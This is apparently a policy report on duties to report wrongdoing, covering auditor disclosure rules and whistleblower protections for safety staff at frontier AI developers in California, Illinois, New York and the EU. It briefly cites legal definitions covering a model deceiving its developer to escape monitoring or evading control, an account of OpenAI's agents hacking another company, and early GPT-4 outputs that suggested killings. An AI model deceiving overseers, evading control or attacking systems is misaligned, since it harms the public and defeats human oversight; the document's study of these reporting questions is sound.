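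Under the SEC's rules, the company must also disclose disagreements with its auditor, even those later settled to the auditor's satisfaction. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, describes the definition of a disagreement as broad. It covers differences over accounting principles, disclosures or the scope of the audit that might have affected the auditor's report.

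Because the company writes this account of its dispute with the former auditor, the SEC gives the auditor a chance to respond. The company must ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the filing. Under SEC guidance (2008), the company should disclose if the auditor declines to write one. The company files the letter publicly, within ten business days of the original filing if the letter was not ready sooner, according to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*.

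Suppose the software company's auditor tells the company that it no longer believes what the managers say, and resigns on a Wednesday for that reason. The company must disclose what the auditor told it by the following Tuesday. If the company writes only that the two sides agreed to part, the auditor can contradict it in a public letter.

The next auditor provides another check. Before accepting the work, it must ask the company for permission to question the previous auditor, and a refusal is a warning sign. The SEC's 2002 proposal included a similar check for lawyers.

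A departing firm needs less courage to write a public letter than to make an accusation, because the SEC's rules require the company to ask for the letter. But the firm responds only to what the company has written. A firm that grew uneasy, never raised its doubts and left quietly may have no disagreement to report.

### The independence rules and the pressures they address

An auditor that depends on its client's goodwill has reasons not to report the client, even when section 10A requires it to. Congress and the SEC have tried to remove those reasons one at a time.

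The SEC's general standard, Rule 2-01 (reproduced in Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*), aims to make auditors independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. An accountant who owns shares in the company she audits therefore fails, even if she is honest and her work is fair. The rule restricts financial, employment and business ties to remove the pressure of personal interest. For example, an auditor with savings in the software company's shares would lose money by exposing the side letter.

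Section 10A also bans an audit firm from selling most other services to a company it audits. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuations, actuarial work, running the internal audit, management and recruitment, investment banking, and legal services. Without the ban, a firm that kept a company's books would be reluctant to find fault with them, and a firm that earned more from consulting than from the audit would be reluctant to upset the managers who buy the consulting. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from its other work for the company. Firms may still sell tax advice and other services outside the ban, but generally only if the audit committee approves them in advance.

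Partner rotation limits how familiar auditors become with a client. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it may each serve the same company for no more than five years in a row. An audit partner, like the company lawyers Edwards described, can come to think of the chief executive as her client. A new partner also has less reason to defend old judgements. But only the partners have to change, and the firm can keep the same client for decades, so rotation does little to reduce the firm's incentive to keep the fee.

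Under the cooling-off rule, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer took part in the company's audit for that firm within the year before the current audit began. Without this rule, an auditor might go easy on managers who could soon hire her, and her former colleagues might later go easy on her. The penalty is well placed, because a company that hires her too soon loses its auditor. But a year is a short wait, and the statute covers only these senior jobs.

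The audit committee, not management, must hire the auditor, set its pay, oversee its work and settle its disagreements with managers, so the executives whose figures the auditor checks cannot threaten to dismiss it. The company must pay the auditor whatever the committee decides, and committee members may not take consulting fees from the company. The auditor must also tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it discussed with management and which one it preferred, so the directors hear about disagreements long before anyone suspects a crime. However, the auditor's pay still comes from the company, and other committees may not hire a firm with a reputation for being difficult.

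The last pressure is the temptation to do too little work and go along with the client when nobody outside the firm will see the working papers. Before 2002 accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a body under the SEC's supervision that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years.

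The inspectors read only parts of selected audits and do not aim to find every fault. The PCAOB (2023) said that most of their findings about illegal acts involved companies lending money to their own officers, which federal law forbids. The companies had disclosed the loans, in their accounts or in documents published with them, but the auditors still failed to treat the loans as illegal acts. These findings show that inspections can catch an auditor who ignores a disclosed illegal act, but they give less reason to think that inspections would catch an auditor who never looked for a hidden one.

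### The proposal to make auditors look harder

Auditors have a broad duty to respond to illegality but a much narrower duty to look for it. They must design their work to detect illegal acts that have a direct and material effect on the amounts in the financial statements, such as breaches of tax or pension law. Breaches of workplace safety, health or environmental law usually affect the accounts only indirectly, through a fine or a lawsuit. Under AS 2405, auditors ask managers about these violations and obtain written assurances from them, but a normal audit includes no tests designed to find any.

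In June 2023, the PCAOB voted three to two to propose abolishing this distinction. An auditor would have had to identify the laws whose violation could materially affect a company's accounts, assess the risk that the company had broken them, and look for signs that it had. She would have had to tell management and the audit committee about possible violations, and then about the results of her evaluation.

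The PCAOB argued that investors lose money whichever kind of law a company breaks. One of its examples was Vale, a Brazilian mining company that agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle SEC charges over misleading disclosures before one of its dams collapsed and killed people. AS 2405 dates from 1988, seven years before section 10A. Some audit firms already did more than it required, such as reading a company's letters from its regulators, but others did not.

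Auditors, companies and stock exchanges opposed the plan, mainly arguing that auditors lacked the expertise it required. A law firm's article on JD Supra warned that the proposal would draw auditors into complicated questions of legal compliance. An accountant can tell whether revenue belongs in this quarter but may not know whether a chemical plant's permits are in order, and a large company is subject to thousands of laws. The PCAOB had limited the search to laws that could materially affect the accounts, but an auditor might need legal advice to work out which laws those were.

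The other main objection was cost. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), the audit firms' trade body, supported some strengthening of the duty, but quoted a worry that the PCAOB's projects would together "fundamentally alter the role of auditors" before anyone had weighed the full consequences. *The PCAOB and Investor Protection*, from NACD, the professional association for company directors, calls the proposal's aims admirable but its form concerning.

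Supporters replied that auditors were missing too much. The Consumer Federation of America cited research estimating that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that fraud destroyed $830 billion of shareholders' wealth in 2021. Those estimates of how much fraud exists don't show how much more of it auditors would find under the new standard, or how much would consist of the safety and environmental breaches the proposal would have added to their search.

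The PCAOB held a public discussion in March 2024 but did not adopt the proposal. Ho (2024) reported in *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* that the board shelved the project in November, shortly after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC and an adviser to the PCAOB, called the decision "a total capitulation to the large auditing firms".

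The PCAOB's new leaders dropped almost all of their predecessors' unfinished rules in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). In June they asked the public whether to revisit the 2023 proposal, Ho (2026) reported in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*. The project is now back on the PCAOB's agenda, though the staff are still writing a plan for it. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes a "scalable, risk-based approach" and closer alignment with section 10A and international auditing standards. Steven Laughton, a new board member, has cited the 2023 proposal in arguing for "hitting singles and doubles" instead of home runs, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting*. A narrower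 revision therefore looks more likely than a return to the original.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB is smaller and more cautious than it was in 2023. It survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, then cut its 2026 budget by 9 per cent, to $362.1 million, and its board members' pay by roughly half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). Erica Williams, who chaired the board and was the main advocate of the 2023 proposal, lost her post in July 2025.

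Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the PCAOB's enforcement also fell in 2025, to 37 disciplinary actions against auditors from 51, and that its fines halved to about $17.6 million. The PCAOB completed most of those cases before Williams left, so enforcement slowed more under her temporary successor than the annual total shows.

In August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September it relaxed a new standard, which takes effect on 15 December, on how audit firms check the quality of their own work. But in November it set up five specialist enforcement units to strengthen its investigations (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It is too early to know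 whether the units will bring more cases.

The independence rules may also change. The PCAOB expects to consider a proposal in early 2027 on whether it still needs its own older independence standards where they overlap with Rule 2-01, which the SEC is also reviewing. Neither body can repeal the service ban, partner rotation or the cooling-off period, because Congress wrote those into section 10A. Congress also requires inspections, but they are easier to weaken because how well they deter careless firms depends on the funding and determination of the people who run them.

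### The international accountants' code

Outside the United States, many accountants follow a code written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, or national rules based on it. Since July 2017 the code has set out what they must do when they come across a breach of the law at a client or employer. Like section 10A, it starts with reporting up. An auditor must understand what happened, raise it with management and, where appropriate, with the directors, and press them to correct it.

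The code differs on reporting out. If the response is inadequate, the auditor must consider whether the public interest calls for further action, which may include telling an authority. She may do this without breaching her duty of confidentiality, but she does not have to unless national law requires it. The ethics board's first draft, in 2012, would have required disclosure in some cases. After heavy opposition, the board made it optional, much as the SEC did for lawyers. Under the code, resigning is not a substitute for other action that the situation may need.

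The code covers more kinds of harm than section 10A. Auditors must weigh harm to employees and the general public as well as to investors, and the harm need not be financial. For example, the code says that going to an authority might be justified if a company is likely to sell products harmful to public health or safety. Under section 10A, the SEC would hear of the same danger only if it involved an illegal act that materially affected the accounts.

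Before reporting externally, the accountant should also consider under the code whether any authority can receive the information and act on it, whether the law would protect her from liability and retaliation, and whether anyone's physical safety is at risk. She has no such discretion when notice is compulsory, as under section 10A. Compulsion is safer for her when the law already names a regulator and protects the person reporting, and harsher when it does not.

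Unlike section 10A, the code also binds accountants who work for the company. A junior accountant who suspects a breach must tell her immediate superior, or someone more senior if her superior seems to be involved. A senior accountant, such as a finance director, must also make sure the board is told, try to limit the damage and consider whether to alert the outside auditor. Either may report to an authority in exceptional circumstances, such as an imminent breach that would cause substantial harm to the public. These employees lack the outside auditor's independence, because their employer sets their pay, decides whether to promote them and can dismiss them. The code leaves it to national law to protect them if they report a breach.

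## What safety staff at AI developers may report today

The international code obliges in-house accountants to report, but the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois, New York and the European Union do not oblige any individual employee to report anything. Some laws do protect safety staff at frontier developers who report certain dangers, and some require their employers to provide a reporting channel.

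Suppose the researcher from the earlier example works in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. She found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but her manager will still release it next week.

### What she may report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has since 1 January 2026 prohibited every frontier developer from punishing staff for certain reports. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework and run an internal reporting process. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue tests in January 2026. By July, METR, a research group that tests AI models, was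 listing Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject to the state laws.

Sections 1107 and 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code give the strongest protection to covered employees, who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a catastrophe that has happened, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) if the theft causes injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

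A researcher who tests whether models help with biological weapons almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who guards the company's computers is a harder case. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the engineer is in a sense addressing the risk that model weights are stolen. A broad reading could therefore cover much of a developer's staff, while a narrow one might cover only the people who work on catastrophic risk. The institute expects a court may have to decide.

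SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either a violation of the Act's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. As enacted, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

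- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The Institute's summary refers to fifty deaths, but serious injuries count too. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, so the researcher would have to consider whether the model adds anything to the published literature. She needs reasonable grounds for connecting a test result to a disaster large enough to meet the definition, but she does not have to prove that people will die. A colleague could look at the same result and expect less harm.

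Reporting a violation may be easier. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk that was not a reasonable, good-faith mistake. Suppose the company's framework rules out releasing any model that gives this kind of help until certain safeguards are working, and they aren't. The researcher can then report a broken commitment without estimating casualties. This helps her less if the company wrote a vague framework, because she then has few specific commitments to cite.

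Employees outside the safety team may also report violations. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. A sales manager who learned that the company had ignored its framework could report it. Section 1102.5 would not protect her if she learned only that a model was dangerous and the company had broken no law. Neither law clearly protects contractors.

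SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under section 1107.1, but the section places obligations only on developers. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but most of those involve harm that has already happened. An early warning to the state about a particular danger may therefore depend on an employee who has no duty to give one.

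### Where a Californian report can go

The researcher may report her finding to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can go to any of them first, so she could call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline before telling anyone at work. A lawyer under Part 205 has to start with the chief legal officer unless that would be futile.

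The list does not mention the board. An employee could argue that directors have authority over her, since they have authority over everyone at the company, but if she is nervous she might not want to rely on that argument to contact one. The list also omits independent evaluators, who test models for developers or check their safety claims, and journalists.

The omission of evaluators matters because safety staff often work with them. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece sharply critical of OpenAI, one of them had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents came to hack another AI company, Hugging Face. Another said the company had told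 him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. All three deny dealing with outsiders more than their jobs required. Whichever account is right, telling an evaluator about a danger is not in itself a protected disclosure under section 1107.1.

If the researcher would rather report internally, a large developer must give her a reasonable way to do so anonymously. It must update her every month on its investigation and on anything it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If she has accused one of them, SB 53 allows the company to withhold the report from that person but does not require it to. The other directors must still receive it.

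This process lets her reach the board without relying on her manager's goodwill, but it does not guarantee her a good answer. The company could write each month that it had looked into the matter and found no cause for concern, and SB 53 would not require the company to give reasons or her to judge them.

An employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that she could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, suffer retaliation, and have no claim under section 1107.1.

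If she has a claim, the rules of proof favour her. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons if she had said nothing. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so it must consider how much the retaliation might discourage her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its framework, so the threat of a lawsuit probably deters retaliation more than the fine does.

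A report to the Attorney General stays out of public records, although he may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 sets no deadline for him to respond, and the Institute doubts that he has a clear mandate to intervene if a company has created a danger without breaking the law. But he has shown that he will take a large developer to court. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit in November accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. From January 2027 he must also publish a yearly anonymised summary of the employee reports he has reviewed, which should give the first official indication of how many covered employees report to him.

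### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 20 copies most of California's scheme, including the definition of a covered employee, the thresholds, the anonymous process, the monthly updates and the quarterly sharing with directors. It adds Illinois's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients. It leaves out California's special rules on proof and court orders, and the Act creates no private right to sue, so an employee fired for reporting would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

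That older law is in some ways broader than SB 53. It protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims. She may report it to a government agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member. An Illinois employee in any role therefore has clearer protection when taking a safety concern directly to a director than a safety researcher has in California.

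The 2026 Act also amends the Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the new rules. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR suggests that it may protect an employee who goes to the press. That reading is plausible, but relying on it would be risky until a court agreed. Employees would also have fewer violations to report before 2028, when the requirement to publish and follow a framework begins.

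The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, an earlier draft would have forbidden large developers to retaliate against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 without these protections, though the Act leaves employees' rights under other laws intact.

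The most important of those is section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. JD Supra explains that it protects current and former employees and independent contractors, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that harm to a single person can qualify. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California. But New York's RAISE Act does not require a developer to provide an anonymous channel, respond to the person who reports, or tell its directors about the report.

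The European Union's AI Act applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's part on safety and security. According to METR's summary, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions about risk, maintaining channels for concerns, and keeping risk managers independent enough to estimate risk honestly. They also promise not to retaliate against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year.

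The Code is broader than SB 53 because it treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and its commitments on how staff discuss risk might reveal problems before anyone needs a hotline. But these commitments are hard to check, since an inspector can more easily establish whether a company sent its yearly notice than whether a junior researcher felt able to contradict her manager. The EU's whistleblowing directive gives a firmer right to employees whose contracts come under EU law, and the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for these models, receives their reports through an online tool.

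### Whether federal law displaces the state laws

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it or that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. Congress does not appear to have passed a law yet that would override the state protections. A House draft in June 2026 closely followed the state laws' requirements for frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but its effect on those laws was contentious. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

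Federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, urged Congress to widen the proposed protection. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, safety staff in California could lose their protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 it reached an accord with leading developers that included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and they do not change the legal obligations that states impose on developers.

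### What the companies' own policies provide

In April 2024, OpenAI introduced a 24-hour Integrity Line that lets employees raise concerns anonymously. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) also lets them go instead to a manager, human resources or the legal team, whichever they are most comfortable with. The company also confirms their right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's Attorney General.

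A later version of the policy has separate procedures for AI safety concerns and misconduct. This is sensible because a researcher worried about a test result may not be accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged this version the most comprehensive policy among frontier AI companies. AIWI, which campaigns for developers to publish such policies, had earlier sent OpenAI's leaders a critique of the 2024 version.

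OpenAI's newer policy has a section titled "Our Responsibility to Speak Up", which comes closer to a duty than anything in SB 53. But only OpenAI could enforce it, and an employer that wants to release a model is unlikely to discipline a researcher for failing to object. SB 53 now requires OpenAI to show its directors, at least once a quarter, what covered employees report through the internal process.

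Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists three routes for staff in its *Voluntary Commitments*: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments.

According to AIWI, reports through Anthropic's anonymous channel go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the scaling policy, and reports about the officer go to the company's president. The published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy and leaves other misconduct to internal documents. A researcher who thought the company had kept its promises but was still about to release something dangerous would have to use one of the two other routes, neither of which Anthropic describes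 as anonymous. Sending complaints about the officer to the president avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the president is also an executive. Part 205 sends a lawyer who distrusts the executives to directors the company does not employ. As at OpenAI, SB 53 provides the link to the board, if Anthropic is a large frontier developer.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, does not appear to have published its own whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) links to Google's general code of conduct. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described OpenAI as the only major AI company to publish its policy. Anthropic then became the second. DeepMind's staff may well have good internal procedures, but outsiders cannot tell who receives a safety concern or whether it reaches a director.

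Practice varies elsewhere too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), at least one developer said that staff could report to a board member or board committee. A published policy shows only where a report should go, and when Transformer wrote about the subject, OpenAI had not committed to publishing figures on how many people used its channels or what happened to their reports.

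### The rules beside the lawyer's duty

A lawyer and a safety researcher at the same developer can have different reporting duties. Part 205 covers securities lawyers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, because its shares trade publicly. It would also cover Anthropic's securities lawyers if the company is now public, as *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it. If such a lawyer sees credible evidence that the company is misleading investors about its safety tests, she must report it, but the researcher who ran the tests does not have to.

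The clearest difference is speed. Suppose the researcher submits her finding through the anonymous channel on a Monday, and the company releases the model the following Monday. Her first monthly update could arrive three weeks after the release, and the directors might not see her report for nearly three months. The company would still have met every SB 53 deadline for handling it. In the week before the release, a lawyer required to report "forthwith" could hardly wait more than a few days for an adequate answer before going to the directors.

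The researcher could choose to write to the chief executive or call the Attorney General just as quickly, and California law would protect her for doing either. But she would have to decide for herself that the danger justified the damage to her career, and she would have no rule to cite when her manager asked why she had pursued the matter.

The table compares the lawyer's duty with the rules written for AI developers. It omits New York because the RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions.

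| | Part 205 | California's SB 53 | Illinois's 2026 Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence that would make it unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to conclude that a material violation is reasonably likely | Reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act; good faith is enough to use the internal process | Same as California | Information about systemic risk |
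| First recipient | Chief legal officer, and optionally the chief executive | Employee's choice of the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered employee with authority to act | Same as California, plus the state's emergency management agency | Company channel or a competent authority |
| Speed | Lawyer must report "forthwith" | No deadline for the employee; company must share internal reports with directors at least quarterly | Same as California | No deadline for the employee |
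| Required answer | One that leads the lawyer reasonably to believe there is no violation, or that the company has dealt with it properly | Monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken | Same as California | No fixed form |
| Next step if the answer is poor | Lawyer must go to the audit committee or other independent directors | Employee may go to an outside authority, but need not | Same as California | Employee may go to the authorities, but need not |
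| Penalty for silence | SEC may censure or bar the lawyer, or seek civil penalties | None for the employee | None for the employee | None for the employee |

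## The case for requiring safety staff to escalate

No law written for frontier developers penalises a safety researcher who stays silent, and nobody appears to have published a proposal for one. Anyone arguing for an escalation duty therefore has to draw on arguments made about lawyers, three AI proposals that come close to such a duty, and events at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, when directors say they did not hear about things that staff knew.

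### Three proposals that come close

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered how the US government should run development of the most advanced AI if it took over the work as a single project. Her design would require technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals (such as quarterly), each time they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. The reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, and separate audit and risk teams.

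This is a duty to report up, but it binds teams rather than individuals and mostly concerns what a model can do. A researcher worried about a dangerous practice would use a separate, voluntary dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse's example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical disagreements. The researcher could stay anonymous by having a stand-in present her case, and she could appeal the panel's decision. A skipped test would usually be a matter for this voluntary channel, because the team would have no finding about the model's capabilities to report.

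*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting ladder for independent evaluators, who would work inside a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to allow this. The evaluators would give their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In time, they would also take exceptional cases to a government agency. The first two steps match those in Part 205, but the evaluators would report under a contract with the developer, not under a law. The company's own testers, who know far more than a visitor, would still decide whether to tell anyone what they find.

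The third proposal, *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), compares AI companies' reports on their own safety with company accounts before the 2002 Act, arguing that both lacked adequate independent checks. It would borrow four core provisions from the Act: personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls. These do not include the lawyers' duty in section 307, but an executive who certifies that her company ran its safety tests relies on the staff responsible for the tests to tell her if they were not run.

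### What staff know and directors may not

Edwards's first argument for requiring lawyers to report was that they can see what is happening. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that the technical teams working directly with an AI model will be the first to know if a new danger emerges. She adds that a model could become dangerous while the company is still training it or using it internally, when no customer or outside researcher could notice. Charnock and colleagues warn developers that staff who talk to embedded evaluators may reveal concerns they have not raised with management.

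Several former OpenAI directors say the board lacked the information it needed to oversee safety, which was part of its job. In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release, and Microsoft says the two companies used it for GPT-4. But in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test involved GPT-4 and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the New Yorker.

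Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly attended a meeting of the company's directors and did not mention the test. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards from an employee, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". So at least one employee knew that a safety review had not happened, and a director found out through a chance conversation.

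*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI replied that an independent review had found that the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023 was not over safety. That finding about the reasons for his dismissal does not contradict Toner's claim that the information was inaccurate.

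Microsoft has confirmed the Indian test, but the claim that a second review was skipped, for a later model called GPT-4 Turbo, remains an allegation. Windows Central describes a message in which Altman purportedly indicated that OpenAI's legal team had said the model did not need to go to the joint board. OpenAI's top lawyer disputed this. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, said that, assuming this was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In testimony played the same day, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Musk lost the case, as the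 Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported.

Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, deliberately took his concerns to an OpenAI director. He had early access to GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022 and volunteered for the red team, a group of about 30 people who looked for dangers in the model before its release. The details come from Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and later on his podcast. The first version he tested would help with almost anything. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI then supplied a version that it expected to refuse such requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

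Labenz told OpenAI he thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release, but he worried that the company's control over its models was not keeping pace with their abilities. He asked staff what conditions a model had to meet before release, and they would not say. He decided it was his "duty" to raise his concern with someone more senior, and friends who worked in AI safety suggested the board.

The director Labenz spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. OpenAI soon removed him from the red team, telling him it had heard he was talking to people outside the company, which he accepts he was. When the director looked into this, OpenAI's staff told her not to trust him, and she wrote to him that she would pursue the matter internally. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called it "an interesting question" whether his removal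 was retaliation.

Labenz's story supports a duty to escalate. He knew more about OpenAI's most important product than one of its directors did, and she then relied on the team he had criticised to tell her whether he was credible. Under a rule like Part 205, a named executive would have owed him an explanation before the matter reached the board. But a duty limited to employees would not have covered Labenz, who was an unpaid volunteer. California's legislators removed even contractors from SB 53's protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI also had no published framework in 2022 that he could have accused it of breaking.

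### Why a right may not be enough

Labenz believed he had a duty, but he had no rule to cite. A lawyer who goes over an executive's head can say she had to, because the SEC would penalise her otherwise. Edwards argued similarly that company lawyers needed an order to overcome their loyalty to the chief executive.

Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes a similar situation at an AI company. An employee is worried and her manager is not, so she goes one level higher, often without thinking of herself as a whistleblower. Her manager may resent it, and her next performance review may suffer. Koch campaigns for legal protection and published company policies rather than a duty to report, but such a duty would ease this problem. If the law required every tester to report a broken safety commitment, a manager would have less reason to take one tester's report as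 a personal attack.

Hastings-Woodhouse points to industries that have made it normal for junior staff to challenge their superiors. After several fatal crashes in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew members to be more assertive, because accidents often followed when junior crew failed to get a warning through. The airlines did this voluntarily before US rules required it. At Toyota's factories, company practice allows anyone on the production line to pull a cord to stop it. Employers can therefore change what staff expect of one another without a law, but an AI lab in a hurry to release a model has less reason to try.

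A duty to escalate can also remove the worry that escalating would breach confidentiality. Under the SEC's Part 205 (2012 edition), a lawyer who informs the company's officers or directors does not reveal the client's confidences. A rule for safety staff could likewise state that telling a director does not breach a confidentiality agreement. That would help a researcher in California, where SB 53's list of permitted recipients does not include the board.

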